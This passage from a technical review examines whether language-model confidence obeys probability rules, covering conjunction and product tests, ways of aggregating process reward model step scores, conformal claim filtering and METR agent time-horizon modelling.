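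Jev may have seen the classic problem in training, though Imperatrice and colleagues caution that their results don't establish this. Either way, a developer who tested only that problem would have concluded that Jev never commits the fallacy. Jev's probabilities here are for each option being the correct answer, not for the events themselves, so the experiment shows that Jev often ranks the events wrongly, but not what probability it would give to each.

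Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev for probabilities of related statements. In each of 160 items, exactly one of three labels applied. For example, a text might support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. The study tested a rule of the same form as the conjunction rule, though it didn't test conjunctions themselves. A text that supports a claim doesn't contradict it, so "supports" can't be more probable than "does not contradict". Jev broke this rule by more than 5 points in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen3.8-27B, using token probabilities, did so in 14.5%.

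When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% on 159 of the 160 items. Costello and Watts's formula predicts a total of 1 + d for three such labels, so d would be about 0.14. With that value, the formula predicts an average of 62% for both "one of the other two labels" and "not this label". Jev averaged 62% for the first wording but 67% for the second. A constant d of 0.14 would also keep each average estimate between 14% and 86%, while Jev's answers ranged from 1% to 99%. A pull toward 50% may explain part of the incoherence, but the wording also affects the answers.

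The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When Li and colleagues used token probabilities, the sum of Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 29 points, compared with 12 points when the model stated its probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities for the statement and its negation were both below 50%.

### What models conclude from "probably"

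Many models also make mistakes when probabilities are expressed in words. In a benchmark of 14,320 prompts, Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences including the invalid one from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B", which Kyburg rejected. Overall accuracy on this inference was 42.8%, the lowest of the 13 kinds tested and worse than guessing.

That average includes many small models that answer "yes" or "no" almost regardless of the question. It also includes negated questions such as "Is it false that...?", which even strong models handled poorly. Results on the plain questions are easier to interpret. In one version, two people would each probably attend a party. In another, one person would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation. The last column shows how often models accepted the valid reverse inference, from "probably both" to "probably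 this one". It gives a range because the benchmark asked about either person.

| Model | Rejected invalid inference, two people | Rejected invalid inference, two activities | Accepted valid inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82–95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95% | 94% | 23–66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90–98% |
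| Average of 29 models | 52% | 39% | 85–89% |

GPT-5.4 mini's high rejection rates are less impressive because it also often said "no" to the valid inference (last column). Sonnet and Qwen3 14B did much worse with two activities than with two people, possibly because someone who gives a presentation at an event usually attends it. That makes "probably both" a reasonable guess, even though it doesn't follow from the premises.

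The two kinds of mistake correspond to different rows of the earlier table. A model that denies the valid inference breaks the conjunction rule, since it treats both events together as probable but one of them as not. A model that accepts the invalid inference only assumes that the joint probability is high. If each event has an 80% chance and they are independent, both happen 64% of the time, so "probably both" would be true. The second mistake was more common. On average, models failed to reject the invalid inference 48% to 61% of the time and failed to accept the valid one 11% to 15% of the time.

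The researchers turned reasoning off where they could, so these figures are for quick answers. Hasan and colleagues also discuss a 2026 experiment in which Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities in one fixed format and found them coherent. A model could give coherent numerical probabilities and still fail yes-or-no questions that use the word "probably".

### The product rule on two-hop questions

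Matta and colleagues tested the stricter product rule. They used two-hop questions from a dataset called MuSiQue, which have the same form as "Where was the director of this film born?" For each question they took three numbers:

- The model's highest confidence in any answer to the full question.
- Its confidence in the correct answer to the first sub-question.
- Its highest confidence in any answer to the second sub-question, after being told the correct first answer.

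They multiplied the last two and measured how far the product was from the first. The main experiment used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same 16 answers per question as their test of whether confidences add up to 1. The table also shows how well each kind of confidence did on a separate set of single-fact questions. The calibration error there is the root-mean-square version, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

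| Confidence | Average deviation from product | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.060 | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token-based | 0.268 | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Sampling-based | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.825 |

Verbalized confidence looks by far the most coherent, but it was the worst calibrated and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its deviation is low because the models state nearly 100% for everything. If the stated confidences in the two parts and in their conjunction all lie between 0.95 and 1, the product of the parts is at least 0.9025, so the deviation can't exceed 0.0975, however accurate the model is.

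This makes it hard to compare a confident model with a cautious one, so Li and colleagues also compared Jev and Qwen on only the pairs where the two gave similar probabilities. Jev's average error with negations was still much smaller, at 0.028 compared with Qwen's 0.257, so its advantage with negations did not come from answering closer to 0% or 100%.

Matta and colleagues ran a second test on the same questions. They argue that learning the correct first answer should make a question easier, so the highest confidence in the second sub-question should be at least as high as in the full question. Sampling-based confidence violated this on 31% of questions. The confidence that the model reported about its own answers violated it on only 4.9%, but that confidence was near-certain and again had little room to fall.

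They also ran smaller tests on other models. For five of these, the violation rates ranged from 14% to 40%, but the published standard errors imply that each rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions. When they told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its average deviation from the product fell from 0.244 to 0.144.

### How a coherent model can fail these tests

Both tests are flawed because they compare the model's favorite answer to the full question with a calculation that assumes the correct first answer. The model's favorite answer may correspond to a different first answer.

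Suppose a model is 90% sure that Alice directed the film and gives Bob 10%, but Bob is the right answer. If the director is Alice, it is 95% sure that the birthplace is Paris. If the director is Bob, its best guess is Rome, at 40%, and the rest is spread over cities other than Paris. Its beliefs are:

| Director | Birthplace | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Paris | 85.5% |
| Alice | Elsewhere | 4.5% |
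| Bob | Rome | 4% |
| Bob | Elsewhere | 6% |

These probabilities add up to 100% and break no rule. But the model's highest confidence in the full question is 85.5%, for Paris, while the test multiplies 10% for Bob by 40% for Rome and gets 4%, a deviation of 0.815. The model also fails the second test, because its top confidence falls from 85.5% to 40% when it is given the fact that Bob directed the film. The model is badly wrong about the director, but its probabilities are coherent, because its confidence should fall when an assumption behind it turns out to be false.

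Matta and colleagues argue that the second rule holds by construction, since anyone who answers the full question correctly can also answer the second part. This is true of the correct answers, but the test uses the model's top answers, and "Alice's birthplace is Paris" doesn't imply "Bob's birthplace is Rome".

The product test can also go wrong when the model has made no confident mistake. If two directors are equally likely to be the right one and each has a 90% chance of having been born in Paris, a coherent model gives Paris 90%, because the law of total probability adds 45% for each director. The test multiplies 50% by 90% and gets only 45%, because it counts only one of the two directors.

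A fairer test would use the same three numbers. Let f be the highest confidence in the full question, c₁ the confidence in the correct first answer, and c₂ the highest confidence in the second answer given that first answer. A coherent model must satisfy:

c₁ × c₂ ≤ f ≤ c₁ × c₂ + (1 − c₁)

The lower limit holds because the favorite answer is at least as probable as the answer reached through the correct first step. The upper limit holds because the favorite answer has probability at most c₂ if the first answer is correct and at most 1 otherwise. In the Alice example the limits are 4% and 94%, so 85.5% is allowed. If the model instead gave the correct director 95%, the best birthplace 60% and the full question 85%, the upper limit would be 62%, so 85% would be a real violation.

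Chance variation can also produce apparent violations. If a model's true rate of agreement is 80% both with and without the correct first answer, then with 16 samples of each, the sampled rate will be lower with the correct first answer about 41% of the time. If the 31% counts every drop, however small, some of it is probably noise. Matta and colleagues describe the drops as often substantial, so noise is unlikely to explain all of them. They also point out that the model's beliefs might be coherent even when there is a violation, because sampling might not reflect those beliefs.

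The 31% therefore shows that agreement on a full answer often fails to carry over when someone supplies the correct first step, but it is not a rate of incoherence. An agent might be 90% confident in its sales totals because it assumes that "last year" means the financial year. If the user corrects that assumption, the agent should estimate its confidence again, because the old 90% is a poor guide to the new totals.

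### Coherent probabilities that are still too high

The deviations in the product test are absolute values, so they don't show whether models set the joint probability above or below the product. Even a signed deviation would only compare stated probabilities with each other, and all of them might be wrong. Only outcomes can show that a joint probability is too high. Wang's finding that every model was overconfident on composite tasks is based on outcomes, as is the evidence from agents' forecasts of their own success.

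In the earlier misreading example, the agent stated 97% for each part, which gave a product of 86%, but the true chance of joint success was 72%. Suppose each 97% assumes that the earlier parts succeeded, and the agent gives the whole job 95%. These estimates obey the conjunction rule but not the product rule. Lowering the 95% to 86% would make them coherent, but the estimate for the whole job would still be 14 points too high. Raising each part to 99% would also make them coherent, but the estimates for the parts would be less accurate and the estimate for the whole job would stay at 95%.

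Paleka and colleagues tried to repair a model's forecasts by asking it about logically related events and adjusting its answers so that a trader could make less profit from them. The forecasts improved on the checks that the system had optimized but not on the other checks, and they became no more accurate.

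## From confidence in reasoning steps to confidence in the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, each step can have its own confidence score, and a doubtful step may stand out even when the model gives its answer a 95% probability. Getting a single score for the answer requires combining the step scores, and the four common rules for doing this can give very different results for the same chain of reasoning.

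### Four rules and one weak step

Suppose the finance director asks by what percentage average monthly sales rose from the first half of the year to the second. The model answers in six steps:

1. Add up January to June.
2. Divide by six.
3. Add up July to December.
4. Divide by six.
5. Subtract the first-half average from the second-half average.
6. Divide the difference by the first-half average.

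Every step scores 0.98 except step 3, which scores 0.60 because the table has two different figures for November. The last column below shows the effect of adding six more steps at the end, each scoring 0.98.

| Rule | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Minimum score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean score | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Last step's score | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the step scores applies the chain rule again, provided that each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. Using the product as confidence in the answer also assumes that any wrong step makes the answer wrong.

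The minimum of the step confidences is the upper Fréchet bound on the probability that every step is right. It equals that probability only if the other steps never fail when the weakest one succeeds. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) defends the minimum on the "weakest link" principle, because one error invalidates a proof, and keeps it as the default even though the mean did slightly better in its tests.

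The mean is the expected share of correct steps, a kind of partial credit. Using it as the confidence in the answer assumes that good steps can make up for a bad one, and a model can raise it by padding the solution with easy steps. The last-step rule ignores the November problem, which makes sense only if the last step's score already reflects the earlier work or the model has fixed any errors by then.

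### What a step score measures

Much of the research on these rules concerns process reward models, which learn to score each step of another model's reasoning. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem, a process reward model scores their steps, and one of the rules reduces each solution's step scores to a single number. The system then returns the solution with the highest number. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models beyond mathematics, considers the minimum score, the mean score and the last step's score.

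What the scores mean depends on the training data. If people or a strong language model marked each step as right or wrong, a score estimates the chance that the step is right. Marking steps is expensive, so many developers instead have a model continue from each step many times and count how many continuations reach the correct answer. A score learned from those counts estimates the chance that a continuation from that step will reach the correct answer.

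*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains why multiplying step scores makes sense when they are based on marks but not when they are based on continuations. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and its first five steps leave that chance unchanged. Each step then gets a continuation score of 0.5. The product of the five scores is about 0.03, but half of the continuations still succeed, which matches the fifth score.

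In the same paper's experiments, using the last step's score worked much better than the product or minimum for scores trained on continuations, and the reverse was true for scores trained on marks. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already found that the last-step rule did poorly with human marks and well with automatic labels. For judging whether steps are valid, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the minimum beat both the arithmetic and the geometric mean by a wide margin. A user who sees only numbers between 0 and 1 can't tell which kind of score they are or which rule to apply.

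### When the product is too low

The user asked for each part of the sales request, but not for each reasoning step. In the six-step example, suppose the model divides both half-year totals by five instead of six. Those two steps are wrong, but the percentage is still right because the divisor cancels out, and it would also be right if the model had skipped both divisions.

A model may also correct itself. It might leave out November in step 3, notice in step 5 that the rise looks implausibly small, and add the months up again. A step-level scorer will rightly give step 3 a low score, but the final answer no longer depends on that step.

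If s is the chance that the answer survives an error in the steps, and correct steps always lead to a correct answer, the earlier formula for shortcuts becomes:

P(answer right) = P(all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × s

With the product at 0.54 and s = 0.4, the answer has a 73% chance of being right. If the step scores are accurate, the product is therefore too low as a measure of confidence in the answer when errors are often harmless or repaired. The product is still the right number for someone who needs the working to be correct as well. For example, if the finance director copies the two half-year averages into another report, the mistake of dividing by five matters.

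The product also falls as a solution gets longer, even if the extra steps only restate earlier ones. A 31-step solution that scores 0.98 on every step has a product of 0.53, which ranks it just below the six-step solution with the November problem. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so it raises the product unless the scorer then lowers the other steps' scores.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how often this changes which solution a system selects. For each mathematics problem, Zheng took 32 solutions and replaced one with a copy of another that was missing a step. Zheng then compared the product with the geometric mean, which takes the nth root of the product of n scores and so removes the direct effect of length. The edit changed the selection more often under the product in all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two benchmarks. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage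 points and ranged from under 1 to 27. It was similar in the cases where the edited copy hadn't replaced either rule's original choice, and in those cases every change was a switch to the edited copy.

The choice of rule made almost no difference to accuracy. With a Qwen scorer and unedited solutions, both rules selected a correct answer on 447 of 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On 500 harder problems from MATH, the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. But the rules selected different solutions on 121 GSM8K problems and 216 MATH problems. Usually both solutions had a correct answer, so comparing the rules by accuracy alone would miss most of these differences.

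### Process reward models are overconfident

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the final scores rank the solutions. Halving every score would leave the selection unchanged, so a scorer can select well and still be badly calibrated. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested calibration directly in *Know What You Don't Know*. They stopped solutions partway, had the model continue from each point many times, and compared the score with the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

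Scores were usually too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. With a leading open scorer and six solving models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 to 0.28 on problems from MATH and 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME, a harder competition. One reason is that the scorer is given the partial solution but not the identity of the model that will finish it. The same partial solution may have a 90% chance of success with one model and a 20% chance with another.

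This matters when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 99%, the system needs two tries if each has p = 0.9, but 13 if each has p = 0.3. If the scorer gives 0.9 when the true value is 0.3, the system would stop after two tries, with a 51% chance of success. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the original scores led the system to generate about one solution per MATH problem instead of 64. Llama 3.2 1B got 23% of problems right this way, compared with 48% when it always generated 64. After the researchers recalibrated the scorer, the system used about 64% of the full budget and got 46% right.

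Their recalibration method, quantile regression, trains the scorer to predict several points in the range of plausible success rates. The system can then plan around a cautious estimate, such as one that the true rate should exceed 90% of the time. ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH and to 0.10 or less on AIME. Part of the AIME improvement was easy to achieve because Llama 3.2 1B solved only 0.4% of those problems per attempt, so a scorer that always predicted nearly zero would have had a very low ECE.

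*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) confirms that these scorers tend to be too optimistic. It also notes that quantile regression can give inconsistent estimates, such as an 80th percentile below the 70th. The paper's alternative method prevents this and usually improved calibration further, but only for scorers that already ranked solutions reliably. Even perfect calibration of the step scores wouldn't justify multiplying them, as the earlier coin example showed.

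### Scoring each step or the whole response

Another option is to skip the step scores and judge the response as a whole. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared the two approaches on responses from a fine-tuned Llama model. The model solved GSM8K problems with a calculator, in about five steps each, and answered linked questions about passages from the CoQA dataset, an average of 13.5 per passage. Stepwise scoring flagged a response if any step looked wrong, which is the minimum rule. The table shows AUROC for detecting failures. On GSM8K, a response counted as a failure if any step was wrong.

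| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, stepwise | CoQA, whole | CoQA, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama trained to predict errors | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |

Stepwise scoring performed best with every scorer on CoQA, where the task really is a conjunction because a conversation succeeds only if every answer is right. The model got 81.2% of individual answers right and 16.1% of whole conversations. If errors were independent, it would get a conversation of average length entirely right about 6% of the time. The difference may arise partly because errors cluster in difficult conversations, and short conversations also raise the average.

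On GSM8K the results were mixed. GPT-4.1 mini did far better when given the whole solution, perhaps because it could solve the problem itself and compare answers. False alarms also add up in stepwise scoring. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of good steps, it will flag 23% of flawless five-step solutions.

Mavi and colleagues also tested how well the GSM8K scores predicted whether the final answer, rather than the reasoning, was correct. For the trained Llama scorer, stepwise scoring was barely better than whole-response scoring, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.869. Its ECE was worse stepwise, at 0.144 compared with 0.075, so its lowest step score was good at flagging faulty reasoning but estimated the probability of a correct answer less accurately than the whole-response score. For the activations classifier, stepwise scoring was still clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.738 compared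 with 0.605.

In 60 of 879 test problems, the model reached the right answer through faulty steps. One problem asked about two people's combined ages, and the model assumed without any basis that they were 5 and 15. The answer was still right because only the sum mattered. The trained scorer detected 60% of such cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response. GPT-4.1 mini again did better with the whole response, detecting 50% that way and 30% step by step.

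### Confidence in each piece of evidence

Models can reach right answers from faulty support much more often when questions combine facts. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found this in 31% of cases on a Japanese question set. One question is whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. A model might date Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of 1951 and still correctly answer "Kurosawa", since Tarantino's came in 1994.

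To find such cases, the researchers had models write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Kurosawa, first Academy Award, 1980), before giving the answer. They then estimated confidence in every triplet and in the answer. On 1,000 questions, the best all-round method sampled ten responses from the model and used the share that contained a triplet as the confidence in that triplet.

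The lowest triplet confidence identified correct answers with faulty evidence better than answer confidence did. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.74 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.53 to 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.65 to 0.84 for Phi-4. The mean over triplets did slightly worse than the minimum, which fits the task because one false fact is enough to make the evidence faulty.

Asking for evidence also changed how well confidence in the answer matched accuracy. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.42 to 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.14 to 0.16 for Phi-4. Ishii and colleagues suggest that judging each fact makes a model assess itself more carefully. But writing out the evidence made the answers more accurate, by 7% to 14%. For an overconfident model, higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if its confidence doesn't change.

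The triplet scores still miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. Among 90 false triplets with 100% confidence, about half had a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871. Another 38% had a person, company or place mistaken for a similar one.

### Longer chains

Confidence in the answer should usually fall as a chain gets longer, because there are more places to go wrong. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, models searched for evidence to answer chemistry questions. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast stopped too soon more often as questions went from one hop to four, while GPT-4o tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence. Runs that stopped too soon were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for runs that stopped at the right point.

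Part of the trend comes from how overconfidence was defined. A run counted as overconfident if it made fewer searches than the question had hops and its evidence was incomplete. Every run had to search at least once, so a run on a one-hop question could never count. A model that always searched twice could count as overconfident on three- and four-hop questions, but never on one- or two-hop questions.

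The number of searches is more informative. On questions that the models had failed even when given all the evidence at once, GPT-5 often answered after a single search, about as often for four-hop questions as for one-hop questions, and about 64% of those answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave single-search answers mostly on short chains, and about 79% of those answers were right. So the length of the chain seems to have had little effect on when GPT-5 stopped searching. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

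A system can check each intermediate result before building on it, but a long chain then needs very accurate checks. The pⁿ bound from Liu and colleagues, described earlier, shows how accurate. Suppose the system makes up to R attempts at each of N steps and keeps the first result that passes the check. Let ρ be the highest chance that an attempt is rejected, and α the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, in both cases when everything before it is right. Then:

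P(all N steps right) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

More attempts make the system less likely to give up, but they don't make accepted results more reliable. To guarantee 90% reliability for the whole chain, α has to be below about 1.7% for six steps and 0.1% for a hundred. In one of the paper's examples, a check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, a 100-step chain is then fully correct at least 95.6% of the time, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

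The bound treats every accepted error as permanent, so a chain that can repair its mistakes may succeed more often than the bound indicates. The paper's experiments retained whole answers under different rules and don't test the bound.

### Keeping only the claims that pass a threshold

In conformal methods, the user chooses the confidence for the whole, such as 90%, rather than calculating it from confidence in the parts. The method then removes parts until what remains meets that level. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this to text by splitting an answer into claims, scoring each one, and deleting those below a threshold.

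Setting the threshold requires a collection of earlier answers whose claims somebody has checked. Suppose one of them contains four claims:

| Claim's score | Checked result |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | True |
| 0.90 | True |
| 0.70 | False |
| 0.60 | True |

Any threshold above 0.70 would have left only true claims, though it would also have deleted the true claim that scored 0.60. For each checked answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. With 99 checked answers and a target of 90%, it sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 90th lowest for all new answers.

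If a new answer comes from the same source as the checked ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ordering. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, and in those cases the chosen threshold removes every false claim. For n checked answers and an allowed failure rate α, the method uses the threshold in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. It guarantees:

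P(every kept claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This method requires neither independent claims nor calibrated scores, because the checked answers directly measure how often all the kept claims are true together. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the method deletes more claims. In tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics, while keeping most of the claims.

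Some papers use the same name for a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the expected share of false claims among those kept. If every answer keeps nine true claims and one false one, that share is 10%, but no answer is entirely true. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the stricter guarantee for questions that draw on several documents, and also counts an irrelevant or unverifiable claim as a failure.

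#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over questions. The rate could be 98% for easy questions and 82% for equally common hard ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for chosen groups of prompts, but no version guarantees 90% for any particular answer.

The checked answers also have to resemble the new ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or distracting material appeared. At high targets, filtering often left answers with little or no content. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. If 20% of answers are empty and 90% of all answers count as correct, only 87.5% of the non-empty answers are free of errors.

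This limits the method's use for compound instructions. Suppose an agent's report makes a claim about each of the five parts of the sales request, and the filter keeps three. The user can be 90% confident that all three are true, on average over such reports, but learns nothing about the other two parts. The guarantee covers the claims that remain, but the request as a whole succeeds only if all five parts do.

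#### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time can remove a step that a later claim depends on. In the percentage example, a filter might delete the doubtful July-to-December total but keep the average calculated from it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each kept claim to follow from the question, accepted background facts and the claims kept before it.

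Their method has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. It keeps a claim only if that claim and everything it depends on pass the threshold. The researchers then set the threshold as before, but choose the lowest one at which the remaining argument holds together, rather than the lowest at which each claim is true. Setting the threshold first and removing unsupported claims afterwards also gives sound arguments, but it deletes more claims than the target requires.

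On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% on this stricter standard while keeping nearly 80% of the claims. The guarantee holds even when the graph is bad, because people judged the checked arguments, but a bad graph makes the method delete too many claims. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

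An argument without errors may also stop before the conclusion. At the 90% target, only 64% of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as when they filtered claims separately. The shortened arguments were still a useful starting point. When the researchers set a 95% target and asked the model to fill in what the filter had removed, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, but only to 26% when the model started from separately filtered claims.

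*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids the gaps by sampling complete answers instead of deleting claims. It samples from the part of the model's output range where the claims score well, and calibrates how high the scores have to be. Its answers met the target and were more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depended strongly on one another. But when a model rarely or never produces an answer that scores well enough, the calibration is unreliable because there are too few examples.

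## How failures accumulate over a long agent task

An agent that carries out the five-part sales request may take 50 or 100 small actions, such as opening a file, running a query or reading an error message. The simplest model of such a run gives every step the same chance of success, p, and lets any failed step sink the job:

P(no failure in n steps) = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing a task without an error halves about every 69 steps. At 99.5% it halves about every 138 steps, and at 99.9% about every 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% is barely visible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate.

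### Measuring length in human time

Steps are hard to count because one command can do the work of ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

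Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human time. The 50% horizon, T, is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a compound instruction, the chance of success depends on the total time a person would need for all the parts. If the sales request would take a person 70 minutes and the agent's half-life is two hours, the chance of completing the whole request is 0.5^(70/120) ≈ 67%, however one divides it into parts.

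The constant-rate model also predicts how much shorter tasks have to be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

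Horizons have grown much longer since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test set, and METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report on the results. According to that report, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also note in the update that these capabilities are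 getting harder to measure.

Any time horizon used in Ord's formula is a rough figure. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that a systematic error in the times recorded for humans, if it were as large as the typical spread between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's tasks are also mostly well-specified software work that a program can grade, and agents do substantially worse under a more holistic standard.

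### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Ord had already seen one sign that people's failure rate might not be constant. The human experts succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ to the half-life formula:

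P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the curve looks like one where the rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, like one where the rate rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and a value of about 0.37 for people. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that these results persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate in February 2026.

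The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. With a 50% horizon of two hours, the formula gives:

| Human time for the task | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For 99% reliability, a constant failure rate allows tasks of about 1.7 minutes, and κ = 0.6 allows only about 6 seconds. Neither figure deserves much trust, because Ord found that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own curve but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

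However, the curve can fall even if agents don't get safer as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The rate is constant within each task. On average, one-hour tasks succeed 70% of the time and two-hour tasks succeed 53% of the time (the average of 81% and 25%). Comparing the two suggests that 30% of runs fail in the first hour and 24% of the survivors fail in the second. The failure rate appears to fall because the survivors are mostly runs on easy tasks.

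Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that if each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies its failure rate and is unrelated to its length, then a fitted κ is compatible with any within-task shape of κ or higher. A fitted value of 0.6 could therefore come from tasks where the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which.

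#### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice can help show whether the failure rate rises during a task. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. These two success rates are equal for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as each task's failure rate is constant. If the failure rate rises during a task, one long run should succeed less often than two short ones.

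Zhao applied this test to METR's data. The main analysis pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data and all five in the older data. No version of the analysis clearly pointed to a falling rate. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, there was evidence of a rising rate for none of the ten models in the newer data and only three of the five in the older data.

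The test also assumes that a two-hour task is as hard at the start as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, success will drop faster with length even if the failure rate never rises during a run. Final results alone usually can't distinguish this from a failure rate that does rise.

### The same steps get harder in a longer task

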